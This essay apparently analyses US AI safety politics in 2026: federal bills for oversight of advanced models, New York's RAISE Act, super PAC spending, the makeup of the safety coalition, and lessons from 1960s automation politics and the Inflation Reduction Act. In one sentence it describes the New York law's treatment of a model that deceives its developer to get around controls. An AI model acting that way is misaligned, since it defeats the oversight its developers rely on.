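Lawmakers responded with many bills but held hardly any votes on them. In July, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence,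 and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

### From one large bill to three narrower ones

The federal proposals of December grew partly out of a much broader draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released it in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it combined rules for the most advanced models with provisions from other bills on AI education and the workforce, fraud, cybersecurity, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have preempted, or overridden, many state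 AI laws for three years.

Preemption divided people who otherwise liked the draft. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Some conservatives also objected, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

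In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced only the core of the draft, on oversight of advanced models, as the FRONTIER Act. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. This was the opposite of bundling, because the draft had joined safety to workforce measures and the bill kept only the safety part.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains how the July version would have worked. Every developer of an advanced model would have to publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risks by its release, and tell an under secretary about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models used only internally. An official would license private bodies (independent verification organizations) to check the largest developers.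 The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who joined the scheme, could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy have drafted the SAFE AI Act. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

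| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a model's release | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
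| Who enforces | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the commerce secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Jobs provisions | None described | None described | None described |

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also leaves out employment. It lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, and the reasons it gives for them are public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The legislation, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline with a discussion draft, and its sponsors are asking for comments, so they could add jobs measures.

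The main disagreement is about who should examine the models. Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, supported the July bill, arguing that technology moves too fast for fixed rules. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wanted "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real results, according to Capitol Releases. Private bodies can hire quickly and pay well. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as companies do with financial auditors, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. Government evaluators would not have that problem, but the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

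The bills also differ on models that a company uses but never sells. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test a model before its developer uses it internally. This matters for loss of control because a model that does research or writes code inside a lab could cause trouble before its release.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on the danger Burnham described, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended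 actions that harmed others.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately. If the president signed the act in June 2027, most of its measures would start in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election.

Safety groups fought the June draft. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thought it offered real gains because it would have turned the most ambitious state laws into a better-enforced federal law and funded CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on preemption and ignored the safety provisions. Leicht saw this as a bet that growing public concern would bring a better offer later.

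The bet has succeeded on the wording of the bills. None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. But that wording may have lost Republican support. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican sponsors on the July bill, and the revised version has none, though Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals, and she praises hers for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards. To become law, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and either President Trump's signature or enough votes in both houses to override a veto.

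### How New York passed a law few voters asked for

Low public attention makes a law harder to pass in some ways and easier in others. When few voters follow an issue, most legislators have no settled position on it and nothing to fear from either side. A colleague who knows the subject can then persuade them, with help from scientists who testify and officials who want the powers the bill would give them. Some writers call the federal version "Secret Congress," in which the parties cooperate on matters too obscure to fight over.

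New York's RAISE Act is a good example. Its author, Assembly member Alex Bores, has a background in computer science. Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped his bill with California's SB 53 and a bill in Michigan. All three would have required major developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing risks and for securing their models. Their sponsors had shifted from liability to transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024.

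New York's RAISE Act covers loss of control as well as misuse. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, the state laws count it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The June federal draft did not. New York therefore has a rule on one of the dangers voters think about least, and it adopted that rule without a mass campaign.

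The same lack of attention helped the industry weaken the law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes, and she signed the bill in December under an agreement that followed SB 53 more closely, dropped the ban on release, and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers still have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies have the most influence over issues the public ignores, because expertise and steady lobbying count for more there than votes.

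Lawmakers depend on AI companies for information about AI, which gives even friendly companies a way to shape the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic also helps fund the safety super PACs. A legislator who wanted advice from a company concerned about catastrophe would naturally have asked Anthropic and received a draft that many safety advocates rejected.

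State laws won in this way are also easy to lose. The June draft could have overridden the three existing state laws on developers of advanced AI, according to DLA Piper, and few voters would have noticed.

### Money that avoided the subject

Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, brought far more money to AI politics in 2026. Leading the Future, backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, supports faster AI development. It had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Public First supports candidates who favor safety rules. Committees tied to the two networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but Curi reported that their television and online ads largely avoided AI.

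Advertising on other issues makes sense for a group that wants friendly members of Congress. An advertisement about health care or prices is more likely to win a vote than one about model testing, and the winner will still know who paid for it. But a campaign that never mentions AI cannot make voters care about it, and a member elected this way cannot claim that the district voted for testing. The spending therefore kept existential risk separate from economic politics mainly by keeping it out of public view.

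Campaign spending also failed to elect an ally in the race that mattered most to both networks. When Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him and Public First spent to elect him. Leicht writes that $19 million could not win him the Democratic primary, which went to Micah Lasher, the favorite from the start. Leicht argues that money on one side of a narrow issue attracts money on the other, and that an opponent can often offset a large effort by spending a fraction as much. Congressional leaders have since encouraged members to take no position on AI, and some candidates refuse to discuss it.

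Groups that did campaign on AI have a somewhat better record. Curi reported that Democrats who attacked Republicans over AI policy unseated them in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. It was a strong year for Democrats everywhere, so the attacks may have added little. The Guardrails Alliance, which supports AI regulation, ran advertisements against both Republicans and Democrats over their positions on AI. If more such groups form before 2028, AI may become a more prominent issue, though their messages may be about electricity bills and billionaires.

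### Who belongs to the coalition

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe often disagree about other political issues. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Paolo Benanti, a Catholic friar who has advised the Vatican on AI; and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Sanders, whose politics are far to the left of Bannon's, met Nate Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky in Berkeley in February 2026.

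A September 16 letter to Senate leaders shows which organizations will support specific demands. Its signers included AI safety groups such as Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, along with Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology, and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage (ARI 2026). They wrote that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go further. Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns for cash payments to families, also signed, although the letter asked for nothing on income or work.

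The SAFE AI Act would meet all three of these demands. The revised FRONTIER Act would fall short on the first because it lacks binding federal standards.

The allies agree on less than the list of names suggests. Leicht thinks the wider alliance formed to stop Congress from blocking state laws, a goal that child safety groups, unions and religious populists can share for different reasons. He doubts that most of them would accept a deal that traded state powers for strict rules on a few laboratories. The label "AI safety" also covers people with other priorities. Curi counted Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Matt Little of Minnesota among the safety advocates who had won or were about to win House seats. Rutinel sponsored a Colorado law that deals mainly with discrimination by automated systems, and Little wants a national ban on building data centers.

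Few people outside a small social circle have made existential risk their main cause. In March 2026 a protest against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, most of them men and nearly all white, according to Transformer. In a survey about the field's biggest mistakes, 17 prominent safety experts mainly complained that it was too theoretical and too insular. Transformer also cites research finding that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in the field, especially in technical roles.

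Many of the early organizations share donors and staff with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Opponents can therefore describe the cause as the project of one clique. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as left-wing, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil." Leicht expects employees of AI companies to receive large sums when their employers go public, and to find only a handful of groups able to spend their donations on safety. He wants more groups with different politics, so that a conservative or a pro-technology moderate can support safety rules without joining the left.

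Defenders of the present arrangement reply that one well-funded network can apply pressure where it has the most effect, and that Democrats, who are more likely to regulate technology, can't win without labor and child safety groups. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks extra money adds little once a network has won over a few champions.

A small movement with a frightening message also has to worry about violence from its fringe. On April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat group of PauseAI, which organizes protests against AI development and condemned the attack. Transformer argues that the field raised the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear into ordinary political work. One attack is little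 evidence for that, and Transformer also notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to comparable violence against oil executives. But opponents can use such an attack against peaceful advocates, because the movement has few other well-known figures to counter the impression it leaves.

### What it could win alone

Without mass support, the coalition could plausibly win measures that cost a few rich companies little. These include safety plans, incident reports, and money and legal standing for CAISI. California and New York have already passed laws requiring safety plans and incident reports. The coalition may also be able to win independent checks. The White House's SI Force has given the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, so a law would mostly make permanent what the administration already demands. Congress could avoid a separate fight by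 attaching such provisions to the defense bill it passes nearly every year.

The power to block a model is harder to judge. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current practice of approving releases, and Republicans who accept that practice from Trump might accept it in law. Using the power against a popular product would be more difficult than enacting it. A commerce secretary who stopped a release would face the company, its investors and its customers, all arguing that China would catch up. Scientists could supply reasons to hold firm, but the secretary would also need a public that understood those reasons.

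A ban on superintelligence, or strict limits on how fast models improve, would almost certainly need mass support. The industry would fight either measure because it would lose much of the growth its investors expect. The restrictions would have to last through several presidencies, and the United States would have to persuade other governments to adopt similar ones. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but few vote on it, so a senator who opposes limits faces little electoral risk.

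Some laws would also need public attention after they passed. During the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, officials would have to decide what counts as a dangerous ability and how much human oversight is enough. Companies would send lawyers and engineers to argue over each definition. Safety groups have experts who can answer them, but unlike a union with members in every district, they have few voters who would notice a weak final standard.

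A serious accident could temporarily provide the missing support, and Congress might then pass a bill within weeks, probably one that members had already written. The revised FRONTIER Act would subject developers to more checks but set no binding federal safety standard. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how quickly developers made their models more capable.

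## What earlier causes gained and lost by joining economic politics

Strict limits on AI development would need mass support, which safety groups lack but economic politics could supply. Two earlier American causes joined economic politics. In the 1960s, critics of automation linked it to nuclear weapons and civil rights, and the government responded with an inquiry into employment. In 2022, climate advocates won a major federal law built around investment and jobs, but they lost much of it three years later.

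### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three changes that it thought reinforced one another. "Cybernation," the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labor. New weapons could destroy civilization but not win a war. A worldwide demand for human rights had produced the civil rights movement in the United States. The signers included the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the president of a meatpacking union, and James Boggs, a Detroit auto worker.

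They called peace "the supreme issue" but wrote mostly about work. They argued that Americans could not debate peace reasonably until the country had dealt justly with automation and racial inequality. They also thought the arms race was hiding unemployment. Military and space spending took about 10% of national output, directly employed 6 to 8 million people, and indirectly supported at least as many other jobs. Disarmament would therefore put millions out of work unless the government planned something else for them to do.

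The memorandum's central demand was an adequate income for every family as a right, on the grounds that machines would break the link between jobs and incomes. It also made nine proposals for the transition, none of which would have limited weapons. The closest was a plan to turn old military bases over to communities and schools. The focus had therefore shifted from weapons to economics before any official read the memorandum.

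In the White House reply, assistant special counsel Lee White narrowed the subject further by describing the memorandum as dealing with poverty, unemployment and technological change. He mentioned disarmament only in the name of a committee that would study the economic effects of changes in defense spending. He also noted that Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on technology and the economy, a plan the signers already knew about and considered too timid.

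### Johnson's automation commission

Congress treated the commission as a labor matter from the start. The U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower held the hearing on it in July 1964, as part of its series *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). The law gave the commission a year to study the coming decade. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther of the auto workers' union, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

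In February 1966, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress published its findings in *Technology and the American Economy*. The commission rejected the idea that a "glut of productivity" would soon make paid work obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year before 1947 and 3.2% a year since, a real acceleration but not a break with the past. The commission blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand.

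They argued that the country could automate without mass joblessness if tax cuts and public spending kept growth high enough. To keep unemployment steady, output has to grow as fast as productivity and the labor force combined, minus any fall in average working hours. By the commission's figures, productivity in the whole economy was rising by 2.8% a year, hours were falling by 0.3% to 0.4%, and the labor force would soon be growing by 1.9%, so output had to grow by about 4.3% or 4.4% a year. It had grown by slightly more than 4.5% a year since 1960, and unemployment had fallen.

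The commission still wanted help for people whose jobs disappeared. The table sets its main recommendations beside the memorandum's.

| Subject | Memorandum, 1964 | Commission, 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | An adequate income for everyone as a right | A floor under family income, through better wage-related benefits and wider income support |
| Jobs | At least $2 billion a year of public works, and 100,000 more teachers trained each year | The government as employer of last resort for people who could not find work |
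| Adjustment | Unions bargaining for displaced workers as well as current ones | 14 years of free education, a national computerized job-matching system, and help with moving |
| Pace of automation | Government licensing to control its speed and direction | No limits |
| Weapons | A warning that they could destroy civilization | No recommendation |

The demand most like today's safety agenda, licensing to control the pace of a technology, was dropped. In the introduction, the commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that nobody should think of deliberately slowing technological progress. He also listed fear of "the bomb" among the worries that technology had raised, but thought fear of unemployment was probably the main reason Congress had created the commission.

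The subject faded partly because unemployment fell. It was 5.4% when tax cuts began in early 1964 and about 4% when the report appeared, and Bowen expected the war in Vietnam to reduce it further. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that the economy was already booming when Congress set up the commission to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment." Five members, including Reuther and Young, complained that the report lacked urgency and that the country responded more slowly to social problems than to military emergencies.

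The commission's diagnosis probably mattered as well. Its members defined automation as a problem of too little demand, which ordinary economic policy could solve, and a boom then made it look solved. The signers of the memorandum had asked what should happen if machines eventually did most of the work. The commission had no mandate to look beyond ten years, and it left no permanent body to pursue that question.

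Critics of automation gained a presidential commission and some detailed proposals through economic politics, though Congress never adopted a general income floor. They gained nothing on weapons, but this did little harm to arms control because nuclear weapons had their own institutions to keep them on the agenda. The government already had an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Catastrophic AI risk has fewer such institutions to keep it on the agenda if economic politics leaves it out.

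The critics were also wrong about timing, since mass joblessness did not arrive in the 1960s. A forecast of imminent unemployment is easy to check, and when it fails, people may dismiss the other warnings that came with it. Advocates who tie catastrophic AI risk to predictions of layoffs would face the same problem.

### Do jobs make climate plans more popular?

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions usually means a visible cost now for a benefit later. Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) expected fossil fuel companies to describe any climate reform as harmful to low- and middle-income Americans, so they proposed combining climate reforms with economic and social policy.

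The main evidence for this strategy comes from *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020). It reports a conjoint experiment, the same method Lundgren and Tallberg used to compare proposals for AI rules. The 2,476 American participants chose between pairs of climate plans in the summer of 2019. The plans varied at random in features such as the type of carbon tax, the monthly cost, the sponsoring party, and any economic or social measures, according to Bergquist's slides, *Voter Attitudes, Policy Preferences, and Climate Change* (2019).

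Adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionized clean energy jobs to a climate plan raised support by an average of 12 percentage points, according to the researchers' account in Good Authority's *Protesters want justice*. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* reports that each of these economic measures added between 6 and 14 points and none reduced support among Republicans. Social measures such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage added an average of 11 points. Free college and government-run health insurance also raised overall support, but they reduced it among Republicans.

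A 12-point effect is a difference in how often respondents chose plans with and without an economic measure, not a 12-point rise in public support. Suppose respondents had to pick one plan from each pair, and a quarter of the plans had no economic measure. Plans would win half the time on average, so those without an economic measure would win about 41% of the time and the others about 53%. The gap would be the same even if respondents disliked every plan. Like the message test in which jobs ranked above extinction, the experiment is better at comparing options than at measuring support for any of them.

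Bergquist's team also asked people directly, and 68% wanted climate policy to be part of a broader program that covered issues such as jobs and health care, 18% wanted climate policy alone, and 14% wanted neither. The question didn't mention costs, which makes the broader program easy to like.

A follow-up survey in May 2020 is closer to what AI safety groups might attempt, because it added climate measures to an economic plan instead of adding economic measures to a climate plan. The researchers showed 1,049 Americans pairs of pandemic relief packages. Including investment in wind and solar power raised support by 8.5 points and did not reduce it among Republicans. But building wind farms is a form of stimulus, so it fits easily into a relief package. A rule on testing AI models would have a weaker connection to a bill on unemployment benefits.

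A later experiment found no benefit from bundling. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 2,521 adults in August and September 2021 for *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (2024). One group rated four climate policies on their own. Four other groups rated the same policies, each paired with a second measure. The support scale ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

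| Second measure | Change in support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.27 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.13 |

Only the last two changes in support were statistically significant. The drop of 0.08 is equivalent to one person in four moving one step down the four-point scale. Including a pause on regulations narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives, but only by lowering liberals' support for the package, not by raising conservatives' support. The researchers suggest that people give more weight to the parts of a package they dislike than to the parts they like.

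The two studies can be partly reconciled. The economic measures that Bergquist and colleagues tested were all about work. Marshall and colleagues tested union jobs together with higher taxes on the rich, monthly cash payments and a public health insurance option, so the average could have hidden a gain from jobs. The methods also differed, since respondents in one study chose between whole plans and those in the other rated pairs of policies. The evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that job measures can make a climate plan more attractive than rival climate plans. It is weak evidence that bundling in general wins new supporters, and neither study covered AI.

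Public opinion is one reason to bundle policies, but legislators also often do it to win particular votes in Congress, as Marshall and colleagues point out. Their example is the 2022 climate law, to which Democrats added provisions for oil and gas producers to win over moderates such as Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia.

### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 relied mainly on hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits, loans and grants for clean energy, instead of a carbon tax or a limit on emissions. Democrats sold it largely as a law about investment and jobs. Investment in low-carbon technology was 71% higher in the two years after the law than in the two years before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments*.

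Supporters hoped that these benefits would also protect the law, because companies and workers in Republican districts would press their representatives to keep the credits, even under a Republican president. Those districts stood to receive 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs, according to *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many observers agreed. In February 2025, an energy analyst at the consulting firm Capstone expected most of the credits to survive because they benefited Republican districts, as Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test* reported. In March, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking that any changes be limited and pragmatic.

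In May the House voted, 215 to 214, to end many of the credits early. Grist reported that Republicans represented 18 of the 20 districts that had gained most from clean energy investment, and that all 18 voted for the bill. All but one of the letter's signers also voted for it. Buddy Carter's Georgia district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs connected with the law, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. Carter said he voted for the bill because it would carry out "President Trump's full domestic agenda."

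As Carter's explanation suggests, the jobs did not save the credits mainly because the repeal was itself bundled with tax cuts, border security and most of what Republicans had promised voters. A member who wanted to protect a battery factory would have had to block the whole bill. Moderates from high-tax states used the credits as a bargaining chip for a higher limit on the deduction for state and local taxes, which rose from $10,000 to $40,000 in the House bill. On the right, holdouts in the Freedom Caucus refused to vote yes if the subsidies would continue, according to E&E News' *What's next for IRA tax credits?*.

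Few voters would have noticed a member's effort to save the credits. In a 2024 poll that Grist cites, only 21% thought the tax credits for buying electric cars helped people like them, nearly 40% did not know enough to answer, and 15% thought the credits hurt them. Many of the promised factories were also still years from opening, so their jobs had no workers yet to defend them.

The final law passed in July by 218 votes to 214 in the House and 51 to 50 in the Senate, and ended the wind and solar credits several years early, pv magazine reported. Only two House Republicans opposed it. The Senate had removed a proposed tax on wind and solar projects, as Daly (2025) reported in *Trump's 'Big Beautiful Bill' may end clean energy credits*, but kept a rapid phase-out of the credits. Support for nuclear energy continued, but Republicans already favored nuclear power, so this is weak evidence that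 jobs protect such support.

Local jobs can change votes. In 2023 the House voted on whether to allow new tariffs on solar panels, and 12 Democrats and 8 Republicans broke with their parties. CSIS found that members were more than twice as likely to support the tariffs for each solar factory in their district. Breaking ranks was easier because the vote was about one issue and the solar industry was divided. Manufacturers wanted protection, while companies that installed imported panels did not.

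The AI industry is similarly divided. Anthropic has funded supporters of safety rules, while other AI investors oppose those rules. A Republican could therefore vote for testing AI models and still claim to side with part of the industry. By the same logic, this would be easier on a separate testing bill than on a budget bill containing the president's whole program.

Climate advocates gained more from economic politics than the critics of automation did. By the spring of 2025, the law had helped to bring in more than $400 billion of investment and over 400,000 jobs, according to the analyses Grist cites, and the factories already built remained after Republicans repealed the credits. But the advocates made some concessions to oil and gas producers, and the emissions cuts depended on subsidies that a new majority could remove. A law about climate alone might never have passed, and Republicans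 could have repealed it too.

The law may still have political consequences. Axios' *Clean energy's political test looms now that Trump bill is law* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Democrats planned to campaign on lost jobs and higher electricity bills, while Republicans promoted their tax cuts. Democrats won Congress in 2026, but data centers and the general cost of living were so prominent in that campaign that the result is poor evidence of a backlash over clean energy.

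### Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate policy can create jobs. A clean energy law pays for factories and construction crews, so workers and companies gain directly from it. Testing AI models would employ some evaluators and auditors, but too few to matter in most congressional districts. A common fear about AI is that it will destroy jobs, and current proposals on AI and jobs mostly measure or cushion the losses. Combining those proposals with safety rules would therefore offer workers some protection against job losses, but not a new industry.

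AI companies resemble the solar industry in that their data centers bring construction jobs to congressional districts. The repeal of the clean energy credits may therefore be mildly encouraging for people who want to restrain AI companies. If 4,462 jobs did not stop a member of Congress from voting to cut clean energy, data center jobs may not stop a member from voting to regulate AI. But party loyalty strongly influenced the climate vote, and Republican leaders are friendlier to AI companies than they were to wind and solar developers.

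AI also differs from the automation of the 1960s because the same technology raises fears of both job loss and catastrophe. Limiting computers in factories would not have reduced the number of warheads, but slowing the development of the most capable AI models could delay both layoffs and loss of control. Workers and safety groups might therefore support the same measure for different reasons. This makes a common program more natural than it was in the Triple Revolution memorandum, at least for measures that affect the pace of development.

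The most serious difference is that a temporary law does less to prevent an AI catastrophe than to limit climate change. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide released over time, so three years of lower emissions do some lasting good even if Congress then repeals the law. An AI catastrophe might happen once, with little warning, and a testing rule that has lapsed by then would not prevent it.

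As a simplified example, suppose a testing law would prevent any catastrophe while it was in force, and Congress repealed it three years into a ten-year period. If the danger were small and the same every year, the law would have removed about 30% of the ten-year risk. But if the danger grew with the models' abilities, so that it was twice as high in the second year as in the first, three times as high in the third, and so on, the first three years would account for only 6/55 of the risk, or about 11%. A climate law that cut emissions by the same amount each year would still achieve 30% of its ten-year cuts if it were repealed after three years.

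This calculation may understate the value of a temporary AI law. Testers would learn how to find dangerous abilities, companies would build security that they might keep, and officials would have a record to draw on for the next law. An early law could also prevent harm that the example treats as unlikely. But supporters of climate policy can try to restore the credits with their new majority in Congress, and any further emissions cuts will still help. Supporters of AI safety might not get a second chance after a catastrophe, so they have more reason than climate advocates to consider both whether a law can pass and how long it will last.

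## Whether safety advocates should join a jobs coalition

Unions, economic populists and worried graduates could give safety advocates the votes they lack, but these allies would want something in return. In early 2025, Leicht argued in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that safety groups could side with the workers AI threatens, side with the people building it, or stay out of the fight, and that each option carried a danger.

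### Leicht's three strategies

An alliance with threatened workers suits safety advocates who want to slow AI development while researchers learn to control it. Workers have their own reasons to want a slowdown, and if a backlash against technology companies decided an election, the winners' platform would already include safety measures. But Leicht warned that safety groups in such an alliance would struggle to win over pro-technology officials such as David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar. It's hard to present a rule as helping AI succeed when its other supporters want to stop AI.

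Siding with AI companies rests on a belief they share with many safety advocates, that advanced AI could make life enormously better, though the two groups disagree about how easily it could go wrong. In early 2025 this strategy also offered access to power, because the technology industry's allies had just entered government and safety groups could hope to win rules from them without a public fight. But a later government, elected on anger at AI, might see the safety groups as friends of the industry and throw out their rules too.

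Staying out means offering technical proposals to whoever will listen, without allying with a party or attaching the proposals to a large bill. Leicht thought measures with small downsides could pass this way, but those with large downsides, such as a slowdown or a large international body, could not, because no politician would accept those downsides for something unconnected to what voters had asked for. A few groups could also spoil the strategy for everyone by joining one side, since opponents would then call the whole field partisan.

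Staying out of a jobs coalition has worked better than this account suggests. California and New York passed safety laws with little public attention, and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed an administration that had promised to leave AI alone. By the summer of 2026, Leicht doubted that good safety policy needed mass support, because senior officials were now paying attention (ChinaTalk interview, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*). He also pointed out a weakness in their approach, which gives defenders early access to a model. That access lets defenders repair software before attackers can exploit it, but it would not let anyone stockpile vaccines against diseases that do not exist yet.

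### From everyday worries to structural rules

The Seismic Foundation argues that safety advocates should join because everyday worries can create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* with Seismic, says that extinction messages fail partly because people underestimate exponential growth. A parent upset by a chatbot doesn't need to understand exponential growth, because the harm has already happened. If that parent's anger helps create an agency with the power to inspect AI companies, the agency could later check whether their models can help people make bioweapons.

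Transformer, an online publication about AI, argued more broadly in April 2026 that the AI safety movement needs ordinary people. Alex McCoy, who builds support from the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told the publication that Congress will pass something on AI whether or not safety groups take part, and that organized constituencies will shape the result. In his view, the underlying problem is a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. He sees concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers as "symptoms" of that problem, which he thinks safety advocates describe in other terms. Akshyae Singh, who trains online video makers to explain AI safety, thought experts made the danger seem harder to understand than it was.

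The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that advocates were now paying online creators. Videos on the channel of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, whereas one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. However, watching a video does not commit anyone to voting or attending a meeting.

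The best objection to joining is that the movement could win what its new members came for and stop there. In September 2025, Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* explained why safety would be especially likely to lose out. Movements hold together around simple demands that stay the same, but safety experts keep changing theirs as the technology changes. A movement built in 2023 to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be demanding a limit that companies passed long ago. Safety advocates also have no visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Demands with visible results, such as a canceled data center or a benefit check, would tend to take over.

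McCoy would reply that safety groups are already losing when they act alone. That is a fair point about strict limits on development but a weaker one about incident reports and safety plans. Advocates can also make catastrophic risk concrete without turning to jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists films that made the public care about an issue, including *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war. People can evidently respond to the threat of mass death when someone shows them what it would look like.

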